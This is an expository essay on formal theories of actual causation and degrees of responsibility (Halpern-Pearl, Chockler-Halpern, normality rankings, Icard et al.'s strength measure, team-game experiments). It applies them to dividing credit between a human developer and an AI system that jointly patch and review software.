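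The switch S in the patch example passes the 2005 test because the human's patch is enough by itself to keep the fault from returning, whichever part of the contingency is applied. A single approval on the panel is not enough by itself, so the other votes matter.

Chockler's way of counting gives 1/6 even with the 2001 condition, because the set containing M and five votes has six members, while changing five votes directly requires only five. Halpern's 2015 definition also gives 1/6 if we give credit to parts of causes. But adding another harmless-looking variable brings back the score of 1/2, so that score is not just a mistake of the 2001 definition.

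In an example from Halpern and Pearl, two people vote and a machine records the number of votes in favour. Adding the machine to the model doesn't stop either vote from being a cause. Suppose the panel's software records a subtotal T for the AI reviewers, and the release goes ahead if H + T is at least 6. Changing T from 10 to 5 makes the human's vote decisive. This single change satisfies the 2005 condition, so the human scores 1/2. If the software instead records a single total for all eleven reviewers, the same releases go ahead, but the human's vote acts only through that total and the score is 1/6.

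Whether the ten reviewers could disagree is partly a factual question. Copies of a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and one might crash. If we treat every setting in which they disagree as not allowable, the human scores 0 even with eleven separate variables. But then someone has to decide whether a rare malfunction counts as a possible disagreement. We could ask people whether they see ten copies as one reviewer or ten, but the equations are correct either way.

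### What the human could have done

Now suppose the AI writes, tests and releases the patch while a human watches, and the human can approve the release or ignore it. The software works again either way, and no contingency makes the human's choice matter, so the human scores 0.

If we add a third option, a veto that stops the release, the equation becomes

O = A AND (H ≠ veto)

When the human approves, changing H to "veto" would leave the fault in place, so the approval is pivotal and scores 1. Ignoring the release scores 1 for the same reason. The human now gets the maximum score for every release they don't veto, including those they never looked at. The AI also scores 1, because nothing would have been repaired without its patch.

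This happens because AC2(a) requires only one alternative value under which the outcome doesn't occur. The human need not have considered that alternative or had any reason to choose it. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, adding an option can't lower anyone's score if the equations stay the same for the old options, because every contingency that worked before still works, and there may be new ones that need fewer changes.

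Halpern and Pearl add an option of this kind to their example of two arsonists. Either arsonist may now feel guilty and call the fire department, which saves the forest whatever the other does. Each arsonist's score for the fire rises from 1/2 to 1, because each could have prevented it alone. Halpern and Pearl use the example to discuss a stricter notion, strong causation, which requires the outcome to survive every possible setting of W. The new option stops either match alone from being a strong cause of the fire, because the other arsonist might have called the fire department. They find it strange that the mere possibility of a phone call makes this difference.

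The options a model includes can also affect scores when none of them is a veto. Halpern discusses an example by the philosopher Brad Weslake in which three switches control a lamp, and the lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. In the actual situation, one switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The two matching switches each score 1, since moving either to 0 would turn the lamp off. The third switch scores 1/2. If we remove position 0 from the model, even though no switch was in that position, at least two switches must match, so the lamp is always on and all three switches score 0.

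An election example that Halpern takes from Livengood has a similar structure. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, each of A's supporters scores 1/8 and B's supporters score 0. Adding a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, makes B's supporters causes of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's supporters could then have created a tie between A and C by switching to C. Because this requires eight other votes to change first, each of B's supporters scores 1/9 for the victory of a candidate they voted against, nearly as much as A's own supporters. Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this, because eight of A's supporters could have changed the result on their own by switching to B.

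Removing an option can lower a responsibility score. In his overview for legal readers, Halpern notes that a voter's variable may have a third value for not voting. In an 11–0 election, each voter scores 1/6 if they could have voted for the other candidate. If abstaining is the only alternative, the other ten voters must abstain before one vote decides whether the candidate wins, so the score falls to 1/11.

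Checking whether the software has a veto button helps to identify the human's options in simple cases, but a human without one might still be able to unplug the server or phone the company that runs it. If we include these options, the human scores 1 for almost everything the AI does. If we include only the buttons on the screen, a veto button that the human has two seconds to press counts as much as a week of careful review. We could instead exclude the veto because the human would never use it, but the score would then depend on our judgement about how far-fetched a veto is.

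### Several actions by one person

Chockler and Halpern cite a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that, under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event. "The developer wrote a patch and tested it" therefore can't be a cause with its own score. To get a total for the developer, we need a rule for combining the scores of the separate actions.

Adding up the scores for an agent's actions doesn't work, because the total depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose a developer writes, tests and releases a patch without an AI, and the repair needs all three steps. Each step is pivotal and scores 1, so the total is 3. If we divide the same work into ten necessary steps, the total is 10. Taking the highest score seems better, since it gives 1 in both cases.

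The highest score understates the developer's responsibility when the developer's actions are redundant. Suppose the developer submits two patches, either of which would fix the fault, and nobody else does anything. Each patch scores 1/2, so the highest score is 1/2, although the developer did all the work. Adding the scores gives 1 here.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for teams of agents that make successive decisions with incomplete information. They start from an extension of the Chockler-Halpern score to agents, which they attribute to Alechina and colleagues. For each cause, this score divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of variables in the cause and its contingency. The agent's score is the largest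 of these fractions. If one of the developer's two patches is the cause and the other is the contingency, the fraction is 1/2.

Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent can lower its own responsibility by acting so that changing the outcome would require changing more of its own actions. Their rule excludes the agent's own actions in the contingency from the denominator, so the developer's fraction becomes 1/(2 − 1) = 1. They also replace the largest fraction with a weighted average over all pairs of causes and contingencies, because they think responsibility should reflect how many causes the agent takes part in.

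This solves the problem of the developer's spare patch, but how the AI is divided still matters. Suppose no decision depends on another, and any one of ten patches is enough, one written by the human and nine by the AI. Under their definition of cause, all ten patches together form one cause, so the human scores 1/10 and the AI scores 9/10.

Averaging also makes the score depend on how finely the AI's work is divided. Suppose the repair needs the human's patch and nine steps by the AI. The original score gives the human 1, however many steps the AI takes. With averaging, each of the ten actions is a separate cause. The human's fraction is 1 for the patch and 0 for each of the AI's steps, so the average is 1/10 if all causes have equal weight. If we model the AI's work as a single step, the average is 1/2. Different weights could prevent this, but the method doesn't specify them.

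Triantafyllou and colleagues compare these rules on a four-player version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In their demonstration game, two agents draw 0–0 against their opponents, and the rules are used to score each agent's responsibility for the failure to win. The search finds 19 pairs of causes and contingencies. The largest-fraction rule gives the first agent 1 and the second agent 1/2, because the team could have won if the first agent had changed only its opening card. An equal average over the 19 pairs gives about 0.32 and 0.61, which makes the second agent more responsible. One reason is that the second agent had three alternative opening cards that could have led to a win, possibly with a further change later, while the first agent had two. These rules therefore also depend on how finely we divide an agent's options.

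### Looking for the right level of description

A principle from philosophy might tell us which grain to use. Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include the details that matter to the effect and leave out the rest. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It is better to say that the triangle's being red caused the pecking than that its being scarlet did, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. James Woodward adapted the idea to choosing variables in causal models. Roughly, differences between a variable's values should match differences in the effect.

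This seems to help with redundant sub-agents. The repair doesn't depend on which of the nine supplied a patch, or how many did, as long as at least one did, so proportionality recommends a single AI variable, and the human scores 1/2. But the repair also doesn't depend on whether the patch came from the human or the AI. By the same reasoning, we should merge H and A into one variable for whether anyone supplied a working patch. That variable matches the outcome perfectly, but it leaves no separate human action to score. We could keep the human and the AI separate, but only because we already care about who did the repair.

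For the review panel, all that matters about the AI reviewers' votes is whether fewer than five, exactly five or more than five approve. If we use one variable with these three values, the human scores 1/2 and the AI reviewers together score 1. But if we think the ten copies can never disagree, we should drop the value "exactly five", and the human's score falls to 0. We can't use proportionality to decide whether to treat disagreement as possible.

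Laura Franklin-Hall has raised a related objection to Woodward's version. Suppose a variable for the triangle's colour has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable matches the effect and "scarlet" passes the test. Whether a description is proportional therefore depends on which alternatives we have already listed. The same is true of the veto. If the human can only approve or ignore a release, the choice makes no difference and we can leave it out. If the human can also veto the release, a proportional description merges approving with ignoring and keeps the veto separate, which gives the human a score of 1. But we can't use proportionality to decide whether to include the veto.

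One could instead argue that a person or an AI system is a more natural unit than a sub-agent. Halpern and Pearl criticize a similar appeal to naturalness in another of Yablo's proposals, which tests whether an effect depends on an event while we hold some actual feature of the world fixed. Any event would pass as a cause of any other if we held fixed the fact that either both happen or neither does, so Yablo requires the fixed feature to be natural. Halpern and Pearl reply that much of the judgement of what is natural is subjective. It seems no easier to say whether ten copies of one AI model are naturally one reviewer or ten.

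How finely to divide things may depend on why we want the score. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a traffic accident that a traffic engineer might blame on the design of the road, an educator on poor driving lessons, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. They consider all of these answers reasonable, and each fits a different choice of variables. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how many failures a repair can survive has good reason to count nine independent sub-agents separately, and the human's score of 1/10 correctly reflects nine backups. Someone who wants to know how much credit the human deserves for the repair may see no reason for the score to depend on whether the AI wrote one patch or nine.

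## What counts as default or normal behaviour

Two people can agree on the variables, the equations and the grain and still disagree about what caused an outcome. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults*, a homeowner is on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. Either cooler weather or watering would have saved them, so the weather and the neighbour's omission are both pivotal and score 1. Yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause.

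Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, where people judge two events differently even though they play the same part in the equations. It also arises between events in separate stories. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in anyway, and the man survives. He survives if there is no poison OR there is an antidote, which has the same form as O = H OR A. The antidote therefore scores 1/2 for his survival, just as the human's patch scores 1/2 for the repair when either patch is enough. But most people would deny that the antidote caused his survival.

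A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote and the patch alike. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish them by adding information about what is normal.

### A ranking of possible worlds

An extended causal model consists of an ordinary causal model and a ranking of worlds, each of which gives a value to every endogenous variable. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) point out in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* that a world doesn't have to obey the model's equations, so a world where the human's patch works and the fault remains is still ranked.

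We write s ⪰ s′ if world s is at least as normal as world s′, and s ≻ s′ if it is strictly more normal. The ranking is a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Some pairs of worlds may be unranked, which is different from being equally normal.

Usually we can build the ranking from the defaults of single variables. If some variables have more typical values in s than in s′, and none have less typical ones, then s ≻ s′. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, we leave the pair unranked unless we have a special reason to rank it. We also normally assume that variables typically obey their equations.

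The ranking changes condition AC2(a) in the definition of cause. The witness, which is the hypothetical world where the outcome doesn't occur, now has to be at least as normal as the actual world:

s(X ← x′, W ← w) ⪰ s(actual)

This follows the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who found that people tend to imagine undoing unusual events rather than usual ones. The ranking also grades causes, placing one above another if its best (most normal) witness is more normal than the other's.

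Three worlds matter for the flowers. In "Cool", the weather is cool, nobody waters the flowers, and they live. This is the witness for the weather. In "Watered", the weather is hot, the neighbour waters the flowers, and they live. This is the witness for the neighbour's omission. "Actual" is what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce four rival views of omissions by changing the ranking of these worlds:

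| View of omissions | Philosophers | Ranking | What caused the flowers to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are never causes | Beebee, Moore | Cool ≻ Actual ≻ Watered | The weather |
| They are causes like any other | Lewis, Schaffer | Cool ≡ Watered ⪰ Actual | The weather and the omission equally |
| They are secondary causes | Dowe, Hall | Cool ≻ Watered ⪰ Actual | Mainly the weather, but also the omission |
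| They are causes if someone had a duty to act | McGrath | Watered ⪰ Actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water | The weather, and the omission if there was a duty |

Here ≡ means "equally normal". On Lewis and Schaffer's view, every neighbour who could have watered the flowers is a cause of their death, even those nobody asked. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that this view might also rank Cool above Watered, but with a smaller gap than on Dowe and Hall's view. However, a partial preorder doesn't represent the size of a gap, so it can separate the two views only if one of them ranks Cool and Watered as equally normal.

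Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that ranking absences as more normal than events explains why Moore rejects omissions as causes. People breathe more often than they don't, and law and morality require us to help people in danger, so it seems implausible that Moore considers absences generally more normal. I think Fischer is right, because a ranking can match someone's verdict without being the reason for it.

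### Swapping the defaults

Suppose the repair needs both patches, so O = H AND A, and the human and the AI each write one. The witness for the human's patch is the world where H = 0, A = 1 and O = 0, and the witness for the AI's patch is the one where H = 1, A = 0 and O = 0.

Suppose AI help is the default and human effort is not, so A is typically 1 and H is typically 0. The human's witness is more normal than the actual world because both variables take their typical values, so the human's patch is a cause. The AI's witness is less normal than the actual world because it removes help we would expect, so the AI's patch is not a cause, even though the software would still be broken without it. If human effort is the default and AI help is not, the AI's patch is a cause and the human's is not.

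In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a fire needs both a match and oxygen, but we take oxygen for granted, so we call the match the cause. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we might call the oxygen a cause too.

The results are different if either patch is enough. The only witness for the human's patch is then the world where nobody writes a patch, and this is also the only witness for the AI's patch. The table gives the verdicts when both write one:

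| What is typical | Repair needs both patches | Either patch is enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps, human doesn't | Only the human's patch is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Human helps, AI doesn't | Only the AI's patch is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Neither helps | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Both help | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |

In the right-hand column, when only one party typically helps, the witness has a more typical value for one patch than in the actual world and a less typical value for the other, so we can't rank the two worlds and the witness fails the test. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid calling the antidote a cause in the same way. But here it means that once AI help is the default, the human gets full credit if the repair needs both patches and no credit if either is enough.

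The last row seems worse, because if a conscientious developer and a reliable AI repair the fault together, as they do every week, neither patch is a cause of the repair. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a similar worry from an anonymous referee, that a typical event could never count as a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that judgements of causation are useful partly because they are selective. This is a good answer when we want to know what went wrong, but it seems odd for a developer to lose credit for good work because they do it regularly.

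We also have to decide whether "typical" describes a variable's value or how the variable depends on others. Suppose the AI waits and writes a patch only if the human fails, and the human succeeds. The witness for the human's patch is a world where neither writes a patch. If "typical" describes values and AI patches are rare, this world looks normal, so the human's patch is a cause. If "typical" describes dependence and the AI typically steps in when the human fails, its inaction in the witness is atypical. The witness and the actual world then can't be ranked by normality, so the human's patch is not a cause.

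Halpern and Hitchcock use this distinction for a case with the same equations. Two bodyguards want to look like heroes, so one puts an antidote in a man's drink and the other then adds poison, which he wouldn't have done without the antidote. If poisoning is simply atypical, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because the witness includes the same poisoning but no antidote. If we instead rank how the second bodyguard behaves, poisoning the drink without an antidote is less typical than poisoning it only after the antidote is in. The witness and the actual world are then not ranked relative to each other, so the antidote is not a cause.

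Writing down a complete ranking quickly becomes impractical. The model with five yes-or-no variables, for both patches, both merges and the outcome, has 32 worlds. There are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to put them in strict order, and more if we allow ties or unranked pairs. In *Compact Representations*, Halpern and Hitchcock propose deriving most of the ranking from the causal structure and listing the exceptions. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to choose the defaults and the exceptions.

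### Turning the ranking into a number

The human-authorship objective J is an average of scores, and we can't average a ranking. Suppose one policy will certainly give the human the middle one of three grades, while another gives the best or the worst grade with equal probability. We could assign the grades the values 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0, since both sets fit the ranking. The certain policy is better under the first set, with 0.9 against 0.5, but the gamble is better under the second, with 0.5 against 0.1.

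We could keep the degree of responsibility as the score and use normality only to decide which witnesses count. If the repair needs both patches, the human in the first row of the table above would then score 1 and the AI 0. But this ignores differences between acceptable witnesses, which the grading was meant to capture.

The two kinds of grade are also hard to combine because they can rank different witnesses highest. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an Irish case from 1877, in which someone lit a match on a ship and set fire to a cask of rum. The ship burned, Lloyd's insurance suffered a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court ruled that the match was not a legal cause of his death. In their model, both the match and the insurance loss are pivotal, so each has degree of responsibility 1.

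Normality distinguishes the match from the loss as causes of the death. The match led to the death only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, insurance with Lloyd's, and a mentally unstable executive. If all four conditions are atypical, the match's best witness must include all of them. The loss requires only the executive's instability, so it has a more normal witness and ranks higher as a cause. By the same reasoning, a human who reports a software fault may rank below the AI that repairs it, if the report led to the repair only through several unusual steps.

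But the loss's best witness also changes four other variables, the match, the rum, the flammable material and the insurance, to their typical values. Counting these changes would give the loss a score of 1/5. It scores 1 because degree of responsibility uses the witness with the fewest changes, even if that witness is less normal. A combined score needs a rule for weighing normality against the number of changes.

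Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, offer a measure that produces a number directly. They give each possible cause C a weight P(C) between 0 and 1 for how normal it is. The measure comes from a hypothesis about how people judge causes:

- People imagine C as absent or present, with a probability that depends on its weight.
- When they imagine C as absent, they keep the other cause as it actually was and check whether the outcome fails to occur. This tests whether C was necessary.
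- When they imagine C as present, they let the other cause vary according to its own weight and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The strength of C is the proportion of these checks that succeed in the long run:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Let h be the weight of the human's patch and a the weight of the AI's. If the repair needs both, each patch is certainly necessary, so necessity is 1. The human's patch is sufficient only when the AI's is there too, so its sufficiency is a. This gives

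human's strength = (1 − h) + ha

AI's strength = (1 − a) + ha

With h = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the human's strength is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the AI's is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. If we lower a to 0.1, the human's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the AI's becomes 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The same two patches have swapped scores because we changed our view of whether AI help is normal. The human's strength minus the AI's is always a − h, so the less normal patch gets the higher score.

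If each patch is sufficient on its own, neither is necessary when both are present. A patch's strength then equals its own weight, which is 0.5 for the human's patch and 0.9 for the AI's. Making AI help more normal therefore raises the AI's score instead of lowering it, and doesn't change the human's. Icard and colleagues predicted this reversal from the formula and then found it in two experiments.

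Their measure also conflicts with Halpern and Hitchcock's rule about routine work. If the repair needs both patches and both have a weight of 0.9, each patch has a strength of 0.91, and the strengths approach 1 as the weights do. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, neither patch is a cause.

Icard and colleagues compare their formula with older measures of causal strength. One of these, which they call SP, subtracts the overall probability of the outcome from its probability given the cause. Another, ΔP, subtracts the probability of the outcome without the cause from its probability with it. Causal power divides ΔP by the probability that the outcome fails to occur without the cause. For weights of 0.5 and 0.9, these give:

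| Measure | Both needed: human | Both needed: AI | Either enough: human | Either enough: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icard and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SP | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ΔP | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Causal power | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the older measures are meant for general claims about what causes what, and causal power for cases where either cause is enough. It still shows how much the scores depend on the formula. When the repair needs both patches, the human scores exactly 0.4 higher than the AI on each of the first four measures, but the human's score, which is the part used in J, ranges from 0.45 to 0.95.

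The weights also can't be read directly from how often something happens. In Icard and colleagues' account, a weight reflects both how often something happens and whether it ought to happen, and they leave open how to combine the two. A log showing that the AI helps with 90% of repairs therefore doesn't establish that a = 0.9. They developed the formula for two causes of one outcome, and leave open which other variables to hold fixed in larger models. They aim to predict people's judgements, and don't argue for using the formula as an objective for an AI.

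### Which norm sets the AI's default

Halpern and Hitchcock let many kinds of norm influence the normality ranking. For an AI that now helps with most repairs, different norms can give different defaults.

A statistical norm depends on what usually happens. If the AI wrote a patch in 5 of the first 100 repairs and in 95 of the latest 100, its default changes from not helping to helping. When a repair needs both the AI's patch and a human's, and human effort is not the default, the AI stops being a cause at some point during this change, even if it does the same work each time. We would also have to decide whose behaviour to count, because an AI may write patches in almost every project on one team while similar systems elsewhere rarely do.

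A moral norm need not change as help becomes common. If we think an AI ought to help whenever it easily can, helping is the default even if the AI rarely helps. If we think it ought to leave the work to humans, not helping stays the default even if it often helps. People who disagree about what the AI ought to do will therefore disagree about the human's score.

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we can't use a norm such as "don't cause problems" to decide what caused a problem, because we have to know the cause before we know whether anyone broke the norm. Similarly, an AI can't use the instruction "let humans bring about good outcomes" to set its own default, because it would first need to know whether a human brought the outcome about. A norm such as "don't edit code without being asked" avoids this circularity, since we can check it without knowing what caused the code to be fixed.

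Laws and company policies are often easier to check. If a policy requires the AI to test every patch, testing is the default. If it forbids the AI to release patches, the default is not to release them. But many policies only permit an action. If a policy allows the AI to write patches, writing one and not writing one are both within the norm.

The law can also help us compare different people's actions. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats malice as a more serious departure from normal behaviour than negligence, and negligence as more serious than not noticing the gasoline. Anne's negligence therefore ranks higher as a cause of the fire if Bob didn't notice the gasoline, but Bob's act ranks higher if it was malicious. There is no similar scale for helpful acts, so when neither the human nor the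 AI typically helps and the repair needs both, there is no obvious way to rank one patch above the other.

A functional norm depends on how something is supposed to work. A repair tool works properly when it writes patches, so helping is its default even before anyone has used it. An assistant designed to wait for instructions works properly when it does nothing until someone asks. If developers changed a tool's purpose from suggesting repairs to making them, its default would change too.

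Finally, we could always treat inaction as the default. The AI's default would then stay the same however often it helped. If we do the same for the human, both patches are causes in both columns of the table of defaults. Each patch then gets its ordinary score, which is 1 if the repair needs both patches and 1/2 if either is enough.

This also helps with the veto example from the previous section, where a human who never looked at a release scored 1 for it because they could have stopped it. If ignoring a release is typical and vetoing it is not, the witness is less normal than the actual world, so ignoring the release is no longer a cause. Approving it may still be a cause, provided a veto is at least as normal as an approval.

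But it isn't always clear what counts as inaction. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely failed to breathe. A similar question applies to a repair tool that runs every night. Some philosophers take a system's starting state as its default, which here would mean no patch. Others take the way the system develops when nobody disturbs it, which would mean a patch by morning. On this second view, the AI acts by default, and someone has to intervene to stop it.

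### Choosing a reference action

We could compare what each agent did with one action we expect from that agent, instead of ranking all possible worlds. George and colleagues do this with feasible action-space reduction, a metric designed for situations such as traffic. It measures how much one agent's action reduces another's options compared with a reference action, the "move de rigueur". For example, when a driver blocks a lane, other drivers have fewer safe moves than if that driver had behaved as expected.

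We can apply the idea to the patches with a simple formula. Let n(ref) be the number of useful things the human could still do if the AI took its reference action, and let n(act) be the number left after what the AI actually did. The reduction is

(n(ref) − n(act)) / n(ref)

Suppose the developer has five useful ways to work on the fault if the AI does nothing, and two after the AI's patch. If doing nothing is the reference action, the reduction is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If the AI is expected to write this patch, the reduction is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If it is expected to rewrite the whole module, which would leave only one option, the reduction is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, so the AI counts as having increased the developer's options by writing only the patch.

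This lets anyone see which reference action we chose and recalculate the score with another. It also needs far fewer judgements than ranking 32 worlds. But the score still depends on what we expect from the AI, and it measures something other than authorship. If the AI does nothing and the developer uses none of the five options, there is no reduction, although the developer hasn't repaired anything.

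### The case against defaults

Halpern and Hitchcock list five worries about adding norms to causation, which is supposed to be an objective feature of the world. It might become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that actual causation has all five features but reply that the equations remain objective, which is also their reply about the choice of variables.

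Halpern and Hitchcock also think that norms suit the purposes for which people judge actual causes. Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe propose that these judgements pick out good targets for corrective intervention. If a fire needs both oxygen and a match, it usually makes more sense to do something about the match. Other philosophers would say that both are equally causes, and that we mention only the match because it is more relevant to the conversation. Lewis called such selections "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about the principles behind them. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that practical concerns guide the selection, but they treat it as part of actual causation itself.

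Halpern and Hitchcock don't think all defaults are equally good. A lawyer who claims that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the norms behind the claim. They make a similar point about models in general, saying that the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on the model. Having to defend a default limits the choice, but two well-defended defaults can still give the human's patch different scores.

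Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models don't need defaults. Fischer describes three objections they raise. Defaults are unclear, because they combine standards that may conflict. They are psychologically implausible, because the influence of norms on people's judgements is better explained as a bias than as part of the concept of causation. And they are unnecessary, because better models can solve the problem cases. Blanchard and Schaffer write that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise framework, since a theorist can choose them to get the desired result.

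They illustrate the last objection with flowers that died but would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. We blame the gardener and not the Queen. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this without defaults by leaving the Queen out of the model, much as Halpern and Pearl suggested for Putin and Suzy's plant. Blanchard and Schaffer hold that a model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously.

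Halpern and Hitchcock themselves show, in a footnote about the unnecessary antidote, that a better model can sometimes replace a ranking. They add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, so the man survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralizes it. The antidote is then no longer a cause, because AC2(b) lets us hold the new variable at its actual value of 0, and in a world with poison the man would die. They call this solution "arguably preferable". The new variable works like the merge variables, which removed the credit for a patch that came too late.

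We can also apply Blanchard and Schaffer's rule to the patches. Suppose AI help is so routine that we don't take its absence seriously. We then leave out the possibility that A = 0 and treat the AI's patch as part of the background. As we saw earlier, the human's patch then scores 1 if the repair needs both patches and 0 if either is enough, which matches the first row of the table of defaults. So in this example, recording our view of AI help in the ranking rather than in the choice of variables makes little difference to the human's score.

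Fischer uses a similar point against Blanchard and Schaffer. Which possibilities we take seriously seems to depend on what we consider normal, so their rule is no clearer than a default. Someone who believes that watering is the Queen's job, not the gardener's, would have to leave the gardener out of the model, so the unusual belief would affect the model as well as the verdict. Fischer concludes that if our views about normality are unclear, it is better to keep them in the defaults.

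Including A = 0 in the model also has a drawback, because it requires us to say what would happen without the AI's patch. If the AI has helped with every repair for years, perhaps nobody knows. But leaving A = 0 out makes it harder to see what people disagree about. If one engineer's model contains the AI's patch and another's doesn't, they may seem to disagree about how the software works when they actually disagree about whether AI help is normal.

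Fischer discusses a political dispute over the rise in deaths in the central Mediterranean between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, linked the rise to rescue missions near Libya, which it said encouraged smugglers and migrants to attempt more dangerous crossings. The research agency Forensic Oceanography rejected this, and Fischer interprets its criticism mainly as an attack on Frontex's causal model. Such a dispute is at least partly about facts, such as whether rescue missions changed the smugglers' behaviour. Fischer recommends extended causal models for separating these factual disagreements from disagreements about norms. In the patch example, two engineers could first test what happens with and without each patch, then argue separately about what to expect from the AI.

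## Whether people's judgements settle the choice of model

Asking people might settle such an argument. Perhaps the right variables, grain and defaults are the ones people implicitly use when they judge who was responsible. If people rate a developer's part in a repair as though the AI's patch were background, the model should treat the patch as background.

Using people's ratings to choose a model can only work if the score matches those ratings when nobody disputes the model. Otherwise, when a rating and a score differ, we can't tell whether the model is wrong or the formula is. Team games are a good test because their rules supply the model's equations.

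### Team games

In 2010, the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had people each play a game with three imaginary team-mates. Each player had to estimate quickly how many triangles a complicated figure contained. Participants then rated every player's responsibility, including their own, for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Under one rule, the team won if at least one player gave the exact answer, which is like a repair where any one patch is enough. Under another, the team won only if every player was within two of the right number. Under a third, the result depended on the sum of all the players' errors.

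Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) review the results in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. When several players gave the exact answer and one would have been enough, a player received less credit the more other results would have had to change to make that player pivotal. Blame followed the same pattern when several players missed by more than two. The Chockler-Halpern score explained the ratings better than a plain but-for test, which gives these players no responsibility.

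But people also distinguished between players with the same score. When everyone had to be within two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three, although both had failed. The scores themselves depend on what counts as one change. Suppose A is off by three and B by five. If one change turns a player's failure into a success, changing B's result is enough to make A pivotal, and A scores 1/2. If one change moves an answer by one triangle, B's answer has to move by three before A is pivotal, and A scores 1/4. Lagnado and colleagues discuss a case like this and conclude only that modellers should define the unit of change with care.

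A simpler explanation of the triangle results would be that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone who contributed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this in 2012 with a game in which players tried to click on a moving dot often enough. The team won if C and D both succeeded and so did at least one of A and B. People blamed A more when everyone but C failed than when everyone but B failed. Three players failed in both cases, so if blame were divided equally, A would get the same amount in each. The Chockler-Halpern score predicts the difference. When only C succeeded, only D's result has to change before A is pivotal, so A scores 1/2. When only B succeeded, B's, C's and D's results all have to change, so A scores 1/4 under the 2001 definition of cause. Under the 2005 definition A scores 0, because the team would win if only C's and D's results changed.

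The score matches people's judgements less well when all four players fail. Any of them becomes pivotal after two changes, so each scores 1/3, but people blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues attribute this to C having more ways to become pivotal. C would have decided the result if A and D had succeeded, or if B and D had, whereas A would have decided it only if C and D had succeeded.

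### How much the team needed someone

Lagnado and colleagues thought that people also consider how important a player was before anyone acted, which they call criticality. They recruited 40 people online to judge teams playing the dot game under different rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was under each rule. A simple rule of thumb predicted these ratings (r = 0.97) by setting A's criticality to 1 if the team can't win without A, and to 1/n if any one of n players, including A, is enough. Participants then rated A's responsibility in 36 situations.

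The table shows two of the nine sets of four situations. The ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Set | A's criticality | A's Chockler-Halpern score | Mean rating of A's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule throughout | 1 | 1/3 | 48.0 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 57.6 |
| | 1 | 1 | 82.1 |
| | 1 | 1 | 90.0 |
| Different rules | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31.4 |
| | 1 | 1/3 | 54.2 |
| | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25.1 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 66.4 |

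The ratings rise with the score as long as the rule stays the same. Across different rules, players with the same score can get very different ratings, and a player with a score of 1/2 can get a lower rating than one with 1/3.

People's judgements can even rank two cases in the opposite order from the scores. When four players all fail, each scores 1 if any one success would have been enough, because each is pivotal, and 1/4 if the team needed all four to succeed. Yet people held A more responsible in the second case, where A's success alone would not have changed the outcome.

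Over all 36 situations, the score correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a weighted average of score and criticality correlated at 0.90. That is a large improvement, though the researchers fitted the average's weight to the data. The experiment provides less support for the formula 1/(k + 1) itself. Replacing the score in the average with a plain but-for test lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89, because the two measures give similar predictions for most of the situations. The clearest evidence for degrees comes from individual comparisons, such as the first two rows of the table, where a but-for test assigns A no responsibility.

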